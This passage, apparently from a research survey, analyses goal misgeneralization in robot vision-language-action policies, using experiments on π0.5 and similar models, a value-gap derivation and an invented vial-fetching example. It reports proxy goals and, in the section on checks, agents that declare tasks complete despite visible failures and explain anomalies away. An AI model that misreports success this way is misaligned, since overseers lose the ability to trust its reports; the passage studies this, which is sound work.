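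In the pilot test, a model that never received instructions scored 44.6%. This shows that the training data allow a model to reach that score without instructions, but it doesn't show that an ordinary VLA ignores the instructions it receives. Lian and colleagues also trained an image-only model on more varied recordings and ran it in an unfamiliar simulator, where it almost never succeeded. This result isn't evidence of a proxy goal, because a success rate near zero doesn't show whether the arm did anything competently.

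Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Guide, Act*, tested VLAs that had been trained with instructions. In a familiar, unchanged scene, they either asked the robot for a different object or gave it no instruction. With no instruction, one VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, lifted the object from the original task in 90% of 50 trials. When asked for a different object, it lifted the original one in 94% of trials and never lifted the one requested. The arm lifted something in nearly every trial, so it hadn't stopped working. But the original object was in its usual place, so the arm might have been replaying a movement.

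### Following the wrong object

To tell whether a robot arm is pursuing the wrong object or replaying a learned movement, an experimenter has to move that object and see whether the arm follows it. Chen and colleagues did this in nine trials with π0.5. They kept the instruction the same, swapped the requested object with another, and then shifted the other object 10 cm from the requested object's usual place. A replayed movement would have gone to the usual place. In all nine trials, the arm adjusted to the shift and picked up the wrong object, even though the requested one was also in the scene.

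Nine trials is a small sample, but the results fit a larger pattern. Chen and colleagues had an annotator label 381 recordings of π0.5 in altered scenes or under altered instructions. The arm carried out the original training task in 52% of them and a different training task in another 15%. It did roughly what the change required in 27%, combined pieces of several tasks in 1%, and showed no coherent behaviour in only 4%. A second annotator labelled 117 of the recordings and agreed 91% of the time on whether the robot had fallen back on familiar behaviour.

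In one set of 30 trials, Chen and colleagues changed several parts of the instruction at once, and the robot performed a different task from its training in 21 of them. A robot that ignored language would have kept to the original task, so the changed wording did affect which practised task the robot performed.

The weakness also appears outside simulation. On a real arm, a conventionally trained model succeeded in all 40 trials with objects in a familiar position and in only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. These results count only successes, so we can't tell whether the arm went to the old positions in the 37 failed trials.

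### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

*VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions* (2025) had already described VLAs that associate an object's name with its place in the demonstrations. The experiments with empty instructions, however, suggest that the scene is the cue. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two influences in six VLAs, using five LIBERO tasks in which the robot has to put a named object in a basket. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a *reach* if it closed on the requested object. Unlike a success rate, the recorded location also shows where the arm went when it failed.

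The first test swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. Five of the VLAs never reached the moved object. In 796 of 800 episodes, they closed the gripper where the requested object had been in training. The exception, π0.5, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes but still went to the old place in 121.

This can't show which cue the arm was following, because the old place is both where the instruction's object used to be and where the action always took place in that scene. Zhang and colleagues therefore left the scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it, one that had been the target in other training scenes but in a different position. The arm could then go to the scene's usual target, to the position the requested object had in those other scenes, or to the object itself.

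| VLA | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA mostly take a *scene shortcut*, in which the arm does what it always did in that scene regardless of the request. The three π models mostly take an *instruction shortcut*, in which the arm goes to where the requested object used to be. A scene shortcut is easy to notice because changing the command barely changes what the arm does. With an instruction shortcut, the arm goes somewhere different for each new command, so a skill could pass a quick check of steerability and still pick up the wrong object.

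Whether a robot reaches for the wrong object depends on the tasks as well as the model. In LIBERO's longer tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that π0.5 lifted the same object first in 90% of paired trials, whether it had a new instruction or none. This behavior is closer to a shortcut in which the model chooses an object based on the scene rather than the instruction.

### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

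Zhang and colleagues checked whether π0.5 goes to the old place because it can't find the named object in the camera image. They measured *attention*, the mechanism by which each piece of a network's input draws on other pieces. In π0.5, the words naming a moved object drew on the part of the image that showed it 6.4 times as strongly as on an average part. In the four other VLAs they measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5. By this measure, π0.5 usually located the moved object, even though its arm mostly went elsewhere.

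*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) similarly reports that information about a newly requested target can still be recovered from inside VLAs that often go for the old one. A model may not use this information, so Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of π0.5 while it ran to find out whether it does.

The instruction can influence the arm through two pathways. In the *grounding pathway*, the parts of the network that represent the image draw on the instruction, and the parts that produce the movement then draw on that representation. In the *direct pathway*, the parts that produce the movement draw on the instruction directly. Blocking one pathway leaves the other open and doesn't change the image or instruction the robot receives.

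For this experiment Zhang and colleagues counted reaches more strictly. In two of the five tasks, the moved object was at another target's old place, where the arm might have gone out of habit, so they excluded reaches there. By this count, the unaltered π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 episodes. When they blocked the grounding pathway, it never reached the object. When they blocked the direct pathway, it reached the object in 64 episodes, and its reaches to the old place fell from 119 to 61. The two pathways thus direct the arm to different places. When they blocked both, it reached the object in only 4 episodes, so the improvement from blocking the direct pathway depended on the grounding pathway.

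In a further test, the instruction asked for the orange juice, but Zhang and colleagues fed the direct pathway an instruction naming a second object and kept all instructions out of the image side. The gripper closed at the second object's old place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 of 50 when the direct pathway carried no instruction either. The object's name on the direct pathway seems to send the gripper to that location.

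In the original scenes, π0.5 reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked and in all 200 without the block. When every object is in its usual place, both pathways lead the robot to the same place, so ordinary test scores can't reveal the shortcut.

The outcome was different for π0. With the direct pathway blocked, it still went to the old place in 198 of 200 episodes and never reached the moved object. The two models' mistakes look the same, but π0 may be unable to find the named object at all.

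Zhang and colleagues note that the two pathways aren't fully separate, because the instruction has already mixed with the image before it reaches the direct pathway. The image alone may also draw the arm to an old place. All the trials used one simulated arm in scenes based on LIBERO.

### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

The blocking experiment led to a method for correcting the robot as it moves. π0.5 starts each short burst of movement as random numbers and refines them in small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity $v$, which is the direction in which to change the numbers. The method also calculates the velocity with each pathway blocked:

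$$v_g = v - v_{\text{grounding blocked}}, \qquad v_d = v - v_{\text{direct blocked}}.$$

The differences $v_g$ and $v_d$ are the two pathways' contributions to the movement. The robot then uses

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d,$$

which amplifies the contribution of grounding and takes away that of the direct pathway. (For $v_g$, the block is narrower than in the earlier experiment and covers only the object names and the main camera.) This involves no retraining, and nobody tells the robot where the object is.

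Across all ten tasks of this type with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the target in 52.6% of episodes with the method and 22.0% without it. It completed the whole task in 40.8% of episodes, compared with 16.6% before. With the method, the robot reached the moved milk in 46 of 50 episodes, up from none. Success on LIBERO's original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Zhang and colleagues had tuned the weights on some of the same tasks and starting states, but on episodes where both were different, the share reaching the target still rose from 18.2% to 42.5%.

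Making the robot follow its instruction more strongly can make it reach the right object less often. An earlier method, CAG, amplifies the instruction's whole effect without separating the pathways. With CAG, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 episodes, compared with 21 without it, and mostly grasped the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

These results bear on Shah and colleagues' capability condition. The method adds no new knowledge, so where it works, π0.5 must already have been able to reach the moved object. The earlier failure with the milk therefore looks like goal misgeneralization even under the stricter definition. For the barbecue sauce, the method added no reaches, and the words "BBQ sauce" hardly favoured the sauce's part of the image over the rest, so that failure could be a lack of capability, even though the robot's mistake looks the same. The method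 also barely helped π0, with 6 reaches in 500 episodes.

Zheng and colleagues tested grasping separately from finding the object. A controller moved the open gripper to a point above the correct object, then handed control back to the VLA. When objects had changed places, π0.5 lifted the correct one 93.1% of the time with this help, up from 42.3% without it, and other VLAs improved similarly. The grasping skill was therefore largely intact. But because the controller located the object, the experiment doesn't show that the VLA could have found it alone.

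### Whether a remembered location is a goal

It may seem excessive to say that a robot has a goal when it is only reaching for an old location. Zhou and colleagues describe the failure as memorisation. Chen and colleagues model it as a lookup, in which the robot matches the instruction to the nearest familiar one and moves accordingly. Neither description needs the word "goal", which could mislead readers into imagining that the robot wants the butter.

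The behavioural reply is that "goal" doesn't imply wanting, because Shah and colleagues define a goal by behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues model goal misgeneralization in the gridworld as a scripted path to a remembered square. If that path counts as goal misgeneralization, so should an arm that reliably goes to the soup's old place and skilfully picks up whatever is there. The best evidence of that skill is the nine trials in which π0.5 followed the wrong object after it was moved.

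The objection still has some force, because the scripted path reached the old square from any starting point, while the arms may not return to the old location as reliably. When Zheng and colleagues' controller left the gripper above the correct object, π0.5 usually picked that object up. A skill strongly tied to the old location would have moved the gripper back there. Perhaps memory sets the general direction and vision only guides the last few centimetres. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that the parts of π0.5 that produce movement attend less to the requested object the farther the gripper is from it.

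The models also satisfy different tests. OpenVLA-OFT pursued one goal consistently, going to the scene's usual target every time, but these experiments don't establish that it could have found the requested object. There is good evidence that π0.5 had that ability, at least with some objects, but its behaviour is a compromise between two opposing influences, so a single goal describes it only roughly.

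The summary is still useful for prediction. In the trials with swapped objects, a skill model that predicted the robot would pick up the requested object would have been wrong about every first grasp by five of the six VLAs. A skill model that predicted the gripper would close where that object used to be would have been right in 796 of 800 trials.

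## How a planner turns a skill's proxy goal into a wrong plan

If a planner's skill model predicted that the gripper would close where the requested object used to be, the planner could work around the skill, for instance by asking someone to put the object back first. A planner that relies on the skill's nominal effect can't do this, so it builds the rest of the plan on an outcome the skill won't produce.

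Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues come close to describing this formally in *Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (2021). They call the intended result of a skill its *intent*, and define it as a probability distribution over the courses of events that the skill should produce from each state. A planner can use intents in place of the skills' true effects, and they prove a limit on how much value can be lost by doing so. The limit grows with the distance between each intent and what the skill really does. But it is a worst-case limit for a whole set of skills, so unlike an exact equation, it doesn't show which skill caused a loss or at what point in the plan.

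### The gap between predicted and actual value

Suppose that the planner has settled on a fixed high-level policy, meaning a rule that gives the skill to run in each state. As in Silver and Ciosek's method for chaining two skills, $R$ lists the chosen skill's expected rewards from each state, and $P$ its discounted chances of ending in each other state. The value of each state is then the reward from the first skill plus the value of wherever that skill ends. The planner solves the same equation with its own predictions, which carry hats:

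$$V = R + PV, \qquad \hat V = \hat R + \hat P \hat V.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first, and then adding and subtracting $P\hat V$, gives

$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + P(V - \hat V) + (P - \hat P)\hat V.$$

The gap $V - \hat V$ now appears on both sides. Moving $P(V - \hat V)$ to the left leaves $(I - P)(V - \hat V)$ there, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of values unchanged. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of $I - P$ isolates the gap:

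$$V - \hat V = (I - P)^{-1}\left[(R - \hat R) + (P - \hat P)\hat V\right].$$

The term $R - \hat R$ is the planner's error in predicting the rewards received while a skill runs. For example, if a skill knocks over a glass on the way to its goal and the planner didn't predict it, this term includes the penalty.

The term $(P - \hat P)\hat V$ measures the error in predicting where skills end. For each state, it takes the actual chances of the possible endings, subtracts the predicted chances, and weights the differences by the value the planner assigns to each ending. A wrong ending that the planner rates as highly as the right one adds nothing to this term, even if it is harmful, so the harm has to appear elsewhere in the equation.

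The factor in front adds up these errors over the whole plan. It equals $I + P + P^2 + \dots$, and its entries give the discounted number of times the robot, from a given start, will begin a skill in each state. The sum is finite if there is discounting or the plan is sure to end. Because the factor uses the actual $P$ rather than the predicted one, it also counts visits to states the planner did not predict the robot would reach.

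Other work uses closely related equations. *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the reverse form for known rewards, using the model's inverse matrix and the true values, while *BRPO* (2020) applies the same algebra to two policies instead of two models. The version above suits this problem because it combines the robot's actual behavior with the values the planner already has.

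### Fetching, carrying and pouring a vial

An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A laboratory robot has to pour the contents of a requested vial into a beaker. Its planner chains three skills, which fetch, carry and pour the vial. Each skill visibly halts 5% of the time, perhaps because the gripper jams, which ends the plan. In training, the requested vial was always in the same slot of a rack, and the fetching skill learned to take whatever is in that slot. In 80% of the scenes where the robot now works, the requested vial is elsewhere and a different vial is in that slot.

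Pouring from the right vial is worth 1, pouring from the wrong one −1, and halting 0, with no discounting. In the planner's model, each skill has a 95% chance of having its nominal effect, so the predicted chance of success is $0.95^3$, or 85.7%.

| Outcome | Planner's prediction | Actual result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right vial poured | 85.7% | 17.1% | 1 |
| Wrong vial poured | 0% | 68.6% | −1 |
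| Halted | 14.3% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Average value | 0.86 | −0.51 | |

The robot would do better to stay switched off. But it halts exactly as often as predicted, so a supervisor who logged only the halts would conclude that the planner's model was accurate. *VisualPredicator* (2024), which describes a method for learning planning models, calls a plan *infeasible* if one of its skills fails to execute, and *not satisficing* if every skill executes but the goal is still unmet. The planner here correctly predicted every infeasible run but none of the runs that were not satisficing.

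Where the error appears in the equation depends on what the planner records about the world. Suppose first that its description of the state includes which vial the gripper holds. The planner then correctly rates holding the right vial at $0.95^2$, or 0.9025, and holding the wrong one at −0.9025. Its only mistake is about how fetching ends. The right vial ends up in the gripper 19% of the time instead of 95%, and the wrong one 76% of the time instead of never. The error is

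$$(0.19 - 0.95)(0.9025) + (0.76 - 0)(-0.9025) \approx -1.37,$$

and adding this to the predicted 0.86 gives the actual −0.51.

Now suppose the description records only that the gripper holds a vial. The planner rates the wrong vial at 0.9025 as well, so the two parts of the sum cancel and fetching seems to go as planned. The error now appears in the last skill, pouring. Pouring from the wrong vial earns −0.95 on average, but the planner predicted 0.95, so the error is −1.90. The robot begins pouring with the wrong vial in 72.2% of runs, and $0.722 \times (-1.90)$ is again about −1.37.

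The total is the same, but someone investigating the failure would see different evidence under each description. With the fuller description, checking the gripper as soon as fetching ends shows that the planner's prediction was wrong. With the poorer one, everything matches the planner's model until the bad result after pouring, so the pouring skill appears to be at fault, even though retraining it would change nothing.

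### Longer plans

Errors of this kind can also accumulate from one skill to the next. The standard result on this is the *simulation lemma* (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which bounds the gap between a fixed policy's predicted and true values when the model is wrong by a given amount. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the usual proofs overstate the accumulation because they add the same amount of misplaced probability at every step. For example, if each of ten skills ends somewhere unpredicted 10% of the time, adding the errors puts the misplaced probability at 100% after the tenth.

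Lobel and Parr instead track the overlap between the predicted and actual probabilities. Each skill preserves at least 90% of the remaining overlap, so at least $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, is left after ten. To extend the method to skill models, whose probabilities sum to less than one because of the discount, they add an end state that holds the missing probability.

Klissarov and colleagues count it as an advantage of planning with skills that errors build up more slowly, since models of long behaviours cover the same stretch of time in fewer predictions. The vial plan needs three predictions instead of one for every small movement of the arm. But making fewer predictions doesn't reduce a large error within one of them, and the prediction for the fetching skill puts 76% of its probability in the wrong place.

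The lemma's measure of error also does not depend on where the misplaced probability goes. If the fetching skill had halted in the scenes with a moved vial, the distance between predicted and actual chances would have been the same, but the plan would have been worth 0.17 instead of −0.51. A proxy goal does more damage than its error rate suggests because it leads the robot to a particular wrong state from which the plan can continue.

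### Why trying again doesn't help

Robot systems often respond to a failed step by repeating it, which works well when the failure came from clumsy execution. In *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020) had a robot arm build towers of four coloured blocks. In simulation, it succeeded in 91.6% of 250 trials without retries, 95.6% with retries, and 98.0% when it could also make a new plan. A real arm succeeded in 1 of 10 trials without retries, 6 with retries, and 8 when it could also replan. The real arm failed most often because the tower toppled, and a second attempt at stacking a block may well go better than the first.

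To compare this with a proxy goal, take only the first skill of the vial plan and ignore the 5% of halts. Suppose something reads the label after every fetch, and the robot puts a wrong vial back and tries again. A clumsy skill that gets the right vial in 20% of independent attempts succeeds within five tries with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or 67%. The misgeneralized skill also succeeds in 20% of first attempts, but only in the scenes where the right vial is still in its slot. In the other scenes, the robot puts the wrong vial back in that slot and the skill fetches it again, so the success rate after five tries is still 20%.

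A tester who ran each skill once in many different scenes would measure 20% for both. Repeating the test within one scene would tell them apart, because only the clumsy skill's results would vary from try to try.

If the label reader makes mistakes, retries can do harm. Suppose it accepts a wrong vial 10% of the time, independently at each reading. In a scene with a moved vial, a robot that stops after one attempt carries on with the wrong vial 10% of the time. If the robot tries up to five times, this rises to 41%, because each retry is another chance for the label reader to accept a wrong vial.

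*LEAF* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in a benchmark of 40 simulated robot tasks. A *slip*, such as a missed grasp, usually disappears when the robot repeats the action. A *trap* has a hidden cause that stays in the scene. For example, one lock opens anticlockwise, but most systems first turn the key clockwise, as training or common sense would suggest. The tasks consist of traps, and after a failed attempt the simulator usually restored the same scene, including the hidden cause.

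General-purpose models that controlled the arm directly did recover. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on the first attempt in 50.0% of 120 trials and within three attempts in 86.7%. Models that kept the record of the failed attempt did consistently better than fresh copies facing the same scene, so repetition alone doesn't explain the recovery. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned four learned movement policies on recordings of successful runs. None exceeded a 22.6% success rate within three attempts, and one stayed at 6.5% throughout.

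These traps are physical surprises, and the benchmark doesn't show that any of the policies had learned a proxy goal. The models also received a verdict after each attempt, which the planner in the vial example doesn't get. Still, changing the approach was what helped. A frozen fetching skill can't change its approach, so the planner has to call something else, which it has no reason to do without evidence that the fetch went wrong.

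### When the error passes on silently

The wrong vial reaches the beaker only if three conditions all hold. First, the skill model must miss the same distinction the skill misses, so that the planner predicts the right vial in scenes where the skill takes another. Second, the wrong end state must satisfy the next skill's start condition. Third, there must be no check before the pouring that tests the intended outcome, here the vial's identity. If any condition fails, the plan stalls or the planner chooses a different route.

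#### A shared blind spot

A skill and the planner's knowledge of it often come from the same data. Mukherjee and colleagues used the same simulated runs to train the skills and to train neural networks that judge *predicates*, yes-or-no statements such as "the red block is in the gripper". The skill and the predicate's network also receive the same image, in which a separate program has highlighted the named block. If that program highlighted the blue block instead of the red one, the arm would reach for the blue block, and the network would probably classify "the red block is in the gripper" as true.

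Yang and colleagues formally test for one version of this blind spot by looking for a successful and a failed run of the same skill that produce identical changes when described in the planner's vocabulary. Their method then prompts a large pretrained model for a new predicate that would distinguish the two runs. For the vial, this could be "the gripper holds the requested vial". They prove that if a planning model learned this way is correct about where each skill succeeds and what success looks like, its plans will predict the right outcomes, except where the planning model gives conflicting predictions for the same skill. But if the robot judges success by a sensor that only registers a closed gripper, both runs count as successes and the method has no pair to compare.

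A planner with accurate facts can still produce a wrong plan if its vocabulary lacks the relevant distinction. In a simulated kitchen, Yang and colleagues gave a planner the simulator's built-in predicates and perfect information about which were true. It identified only 42% of the impossible tasks as impossible and produced plans for the other 58%. With the vocabulary their method learned, it identified all the impossible tasks.

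The planner can avoid the error before the robot moves, unless its model of the skill has the same blind spot. Suppose the model predicts that the fetching skill will pick the wrong vial whenever the requested one is out of its slot, and the planner can detect when this happens. The planner would run the plan only in the 20% of scenes where the skill works and do nothing in the others, for an average value of 0.17. A cruder model that averaged over all scenes would correctly rate the plan at −0.51. The planner would then never run the plan, avoiding the harm but also losing the benefit in scenes where the skill works.

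Khetarpal and colleagues formalise the finer-grained version as *affordances*. A skill is an affordance in a state if it comes close enough to its intended outcome there, and the planner considers only those skills. They trained a classifier to recognise these cases based on whether the skill had achieved its intended outcome, so someone still has to measure that outcome at some stage.

#### Start conditions

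The next skill's start condition is often the only check that can stop a plan from continuing after a wrong result, but designers usually write it only to ensure that the next skill will work. A carrying skill, for example, requires a vial in the gripper and works equally well with any vial of the same shape, so a condition written only for that skill need not specify which vial.

A system that learns its own start conditions tends to make the same omission. Yang and colleagues observed that their method invented predicates mostly for start conditions, because a skill's effect usually needs representing only when another skill depends on it. Neither carrying nor pouring depends on the identity of the vial, though it matters to the person who asked for it. Yang and colleagues needed a separate mechanism for skills that no other skill follows, such as spreading peanut butter, because the model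 would otherwise have omitted their results.

This problem is worse for the last skill in a plan, because no later skill has a start condition that could exclude its result. If the pouring skill had a proxy goal, such as pouring into whichever container stood on the left, only a check on the final outcome could detect it.

Suppose instead that the carrying skill may start only if the gripper holds the requested vial, and that the robot can tell whether it does. The plan now stalls after the fetch in every scene with a moved vial. The robot still pours the right vial in 17.1% of runs, it never pours the wrong one, and the value of the plan rises from −0.51 to 0.17. The fetching skill is no better than before, but the robot now detects its error.

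The next step depends on how the system handles a stall. In Mukherjee and colleagues' design, the robot checks the start conditions of the earlier skills in reverse order until it finds one that it can run, and continues from there. It tries each skill up to five times before making a new plan, and it makes at most five plans. These retries would not help with a misgeneralized fetching skill. The new plan would rely on the same expected effects, so it could easily use the same skill again. The robot would get past the problem only if its library had another way to find the vial, such as a skill that scans the labels.

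A start condition can also stop the error by luck. If the wrong vial is too wide for the pouring skill, the robot halts there, and someone comes to look. Errors therefore last through the most steps when the wrong object is easy to confuse with the right one and just as easy to handle. Skills that tolerate a wider range of starting states reduce the breakdowns at handovers that Rui and colleagues found in household robot skills, but they will sometimes make silent errors more common, because some of those breakdowns would have stopped a plan that had already gone wrong.

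#### Checks that look at the wrong thing

Many systems check that a skill has finished and that the next one can start, without checking what the first one achieved. Mukherjee and colleagues report that their system uses a skill's expected effects only while planning, and that the corresponding predicates are "never evaluated" during execution. The system does test the final goal and the next skill's start conditions, which name particular blocks, so a wrong block would probably cause a stall, as long as the predicates could tell the blocks apart.

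Failures without any error signal are common. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 49% of failures were placement errors, and in 93% of those, the program finished without an error although the object was in the wrong position. *Beyond Sequential Interaction* (2026) found a similar pattern in software, where a planner divided office tasks among several workers that operated a computer through its screen. In 111 of 125 failed tasks, the system reported success although the final state was wrong. A mistake by a single worker caused 53% of these silent failures, and the planner's division and merging of the work caused 30%.

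Neither study sorted its failures by whether a component had pursued a proxy goal, and many of the misplaced objects were probably just placed clumsily. The figures are evidence that the check is missing, which lets through errors from any cause.

Having the planner look at the result isn't always enough. In *RUIBench*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave capable general-purpose agents cameras and robot arms and found that the agents often declared a task complete despite failures they could have observed. Checking that each action had worked didn't guarantee that the task was complete. Xie and colleagues report that agents often noticed subtle anomalies, explained them away and claimed success. A check on the vial therefore has to compare the label with the request, because a general look at the scene will show a vial in a gripper, as planned.

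A check helps the current run only if it comes before the pouring. Reading the label right after the fetch stops the plan while the robot can still put the vial back, and gives the same value, 0.17, as a strict start condition. A check after the pouring finds the same mistake but leaves the value of that run at −0.51. It can help later runs if someone uses the finding to correct the skill model. A success detector can do either check, but one trained on scenes where every vial was in its slot may fail to detect the skill's mistake.

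### One flawed skill in many plans

Klissarov and colleagues compare skills to functions in a software library, which maintainers can debug without considering every program that uses them. For the same reason, a fault in a widely used function affects all of those programs.

The equation for the value gap has the same structure. The bracket contains the error for each state and the skill that the planner would run there. If the planner's valuation of the outcomes is held fixed, that error depends on the skill and its model, not on the plan that led to the state. The plan determines only how often the robot reaches the state, through the factor $(I - P)^{-1}$. Plans to heat, store or discard a sample would all begin with the same fetch, and all three would handle the wrong vial in most scenes, though discarding the wrong sample is worse than storing it. A plan that runs only when the rack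 is in its original order isn't affected.

Plans that call the flawed skill several times can do much worse. If a mixture needs three vials, and someone has moved each one independently in 80% of scenes, the robot fetches all three correctly only $0.2^3$ of the time, or 0.8%, even if it never halts. If someone instead rearranges the whole rack at once in 80% of scenes, the three errors occur together, and the robot still fetches all three correctly 20% of the time.

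Double-checking can also fail when both checks use the same skill. Suppose the planner fetches the sample again and repeats a measurement to confirm the result. Both fetches go to the same slot, so the planner measures the same wrong vial twice and gets matching results. The repetition would catch a measurement error, but here it only adds false confidence. Using a second skill that locates the vial by its label would make the comparison informative.

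### Why reliance is enough

An optimising planner can make a model's errors more harmful. If it compares thousands of plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value, it tends to favour plans whose value the model overstates. Suppose the laboratory robot could also ask a technician to fetch the vial, and that this option is worth 0.5 both in the planner's model and in reality. The model predicts a value of 0.86 for sending the robot, so the planner chooses that option, although it is actually worth 1.01 less than asking the technician.

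Lobel and Parr argue that the loss from choosing with a wrong model is at most the error in valuing the plan that is actually best plus the error in valuing the plan the planner chose. The error is zero for the technician and 1.37 for the robot's own plan, which contains the fetching skill, so the whole loss comes from overrating the robot's plan.

The failure can occur without this comparison, however. The derivation of the value gap assumed a fixed policy, with no search over alternatives. A planner with a single three-step recipe for the task would still pour the wrong vial in 68.6% of runs, as long as it assumes the skill had its nominal effect and continues.

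More computation doesn't help, because 0.857 is already the exact answer to the planner's equation. Khetarpal and colleagues found something similar in a small simulated taxi task, where the driver lost points for dropping a passenger off in the wrong place. Restricting the planner to the relevant skills didn't raise its success rate when the model stayed the same, but applying the restriction while learning the model helped. Their skills worked as intended, so the experiment concerns inaccurate models in general, not proxy goals.

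Giving the planner a larger penalty for the wrong result doesn't help either. If the designers change the value of pouring the wrong vial from −1 to −10, the predicted value stays at 0.86 and the planner chooses the same plan, because its skill model gives that outcome no chance of happening. The actual value falls to −6.69. The planner's goal is correct both before and after the change, but the penalty can't affect the choice of plan when the skill model leaves out the penalized outcome.

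## What happens when robot planners command flawed skills

The planner in the vial example did not check the scene between skills. Many robot planners do, using a new camera image after each command to choose the next one. Such a planner could detect that the gripper holds the wrong vial and try something else. Experiments on complete systems suggest that this works only under certain conditions. Most of these experiments record only whether the robot finished its task, so the reason for a failure must often be inferred.

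### How the planner and the skill share control

Besides the planner, the VLA and the termination condition, the options-style loop of Hu and colleagues at Google DeepMind has a memory module that collects recent observations for the planner and a module that can turn the camera images into text.

Let $I$ be the user's instruction, $o_t$ the current observation, $\mathbf{o}$ the processed history and $l$ a command. The probability that the robot makes movement $a$ is then a sum over all the commands the planner might give:

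$$\pi(a \mid \mathbf{o}, I) = \sum_{l} \pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t, l)\;\pi_{\text{planner}}(l \mid \mathbf{o}, I).$$

The user's instruction affects the movement only through the planner's command $l$. If a VLA has lost all steerability, it moves the same way whatever the command. Its factor then no longer depends on $l$, so we can take it out of the sum over commands, and the planner's probabilities add up to one. This leaves $\pi_{\text{VLA}}(a \mid o_t)$, so the robot behaves the same way whichever planner it uses.

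A planner may have more influence than this over a skill with a proxy goal. The π models that went to the named object's old location brought the wrong object, but they did respond to their commands. A planner that had information about this behavior could use it.

### With and without a planner

Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments on a simulated two-armed robot at a table. They tested three kinds of tasks, with five tasks of each kind and 200 trials per task. Short tasks involve moving one object. Long tasks combine two or three such moves, for example putting three cubes into the green cup. Reasoning tasks describe the object indirectly, as in "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl", which means the lime.

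They compared three systems that use the same VLA. The flat system passes the user's instruction straight to the VLA. The naive hierarchy adds a planner that answers without reasoning first, sees only raw images, has no memory and regains control on a fixed timer. In the best hierarchy, the planner reasons before answering and receives lessons from earlier attempts and a text description of the scene. A success detector decides when each step is over.

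| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Reasoning tasks | Fruits placed by a real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Flat VLA | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 |

The naive planner added nothing on short tasks, where the VLA could already follow the instruction. The gains came from breaking up long instructions and translating indirect ones. The table therefore shows that a planner can avoid commands its skill handles badly, but it contains no evidence about proxy goals because it doesn't record what the arm did in the failed trials.

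In simulation, the best system also had information that a real robot lacks, such as exactly which objects were touching. For the real robot, which had to put fruit on plates of matching colour, Hu and colleagues replaced this information with object locations estimated from camera images. In one recorded run, the robot misplaced a fruit and then recovered. This looks like an ordinary execution error, since the same VLA succeeded on a later attempt.

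The planner didn't reliably understand the scene from camera images alone. An otherwise standard system completed 38.8% of long tasks with raw images, 47.9% with an added description based on estimated object locations, and 52.4% with exact contact information added instead. A description that the model wrote from the image alone didn't help.

### Narrowing the skill

To find out whether a flawed skill causes plans to fail, an experimenter has to change the skill and keep the planner the same. Hu and colleagues came closest to this in a second simulated setup, which combined π0.5 with planners from the Qwen3-VL family and scenes from LIBERO. One task was to put "the condiment you would put on a hot dog" in a basket, then "the drink you would pour over cereal". The planner had to turn these descriptions into commands about ketchup and milk.

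The robot succeeded in 73.3% of trials with the ordinary π0.5, but in 32.0% after Hu and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on a single instruction. They report that the skill overfitted to that instruction and became less steerable, meaning less responsive to other instructions.

It's unclear whether the narrowed skill also had a proxy goal, because the study doesn't report which objects it reached for. It can't have carried out its one practised instruction every time, because each task needs two different objects in the basket and such a skill should have failed almost every trial. Narrow training may also have made the skill worse at grasping in general, which could explain some of the drop.

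Larger planners did not consistently do better in this setup. Success was 76.0% with a planner of 4 billion parameters, 70.7% with 8 billion and 73.3% with 32 billion. But these trials used the ordinary π0.5, so they don't show whether a larger planner could have compensated for the narrowed version.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar result in the main simulator. They took a small VLA trained on real robots and trained it further on demonstrations from that simulator, which should have helped. Instead, success fell from 63.4% to 54.6% on short tasks and from 41.3% to 7.5% on long tasks. They think the extra training made the VLA worse at following instructions, including slightly reworded ones.

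A rough calculation supports this explanation over plain clumsiness. Judging by the short tasks, a single move was 86% as likely to succeed as before. Three such moves in a row would be 64% as likely to succeed, which would have reduced success on long tasks to about 26%, but the actual figure was far lower.

### Deciding that a step is finished

A planner also needs to know when to give its next command. Hu and colleagues compared three termination conditions. On long tasks, the robot succeeded in 57.4% of trials with a success detector, 52.4% with an eight-second timer, and 43.5% when the planner had to predict how long each step would take. The detector used the simulator's internal state, so it was more accurate than a camera-based one would be. Hu and colleagues recommend four to eight seconds for fixed timers, because longer intervals used up the time available for tasks with several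 steps.

They then randomly corrupted the detector's reports. An error rate of 10% did no harm. At 30% and 50%, false reports of success did much more damage than false reports of failure, probably because a false success made the planner move on to the next command. After a false report of failure, the next check was usually correct.

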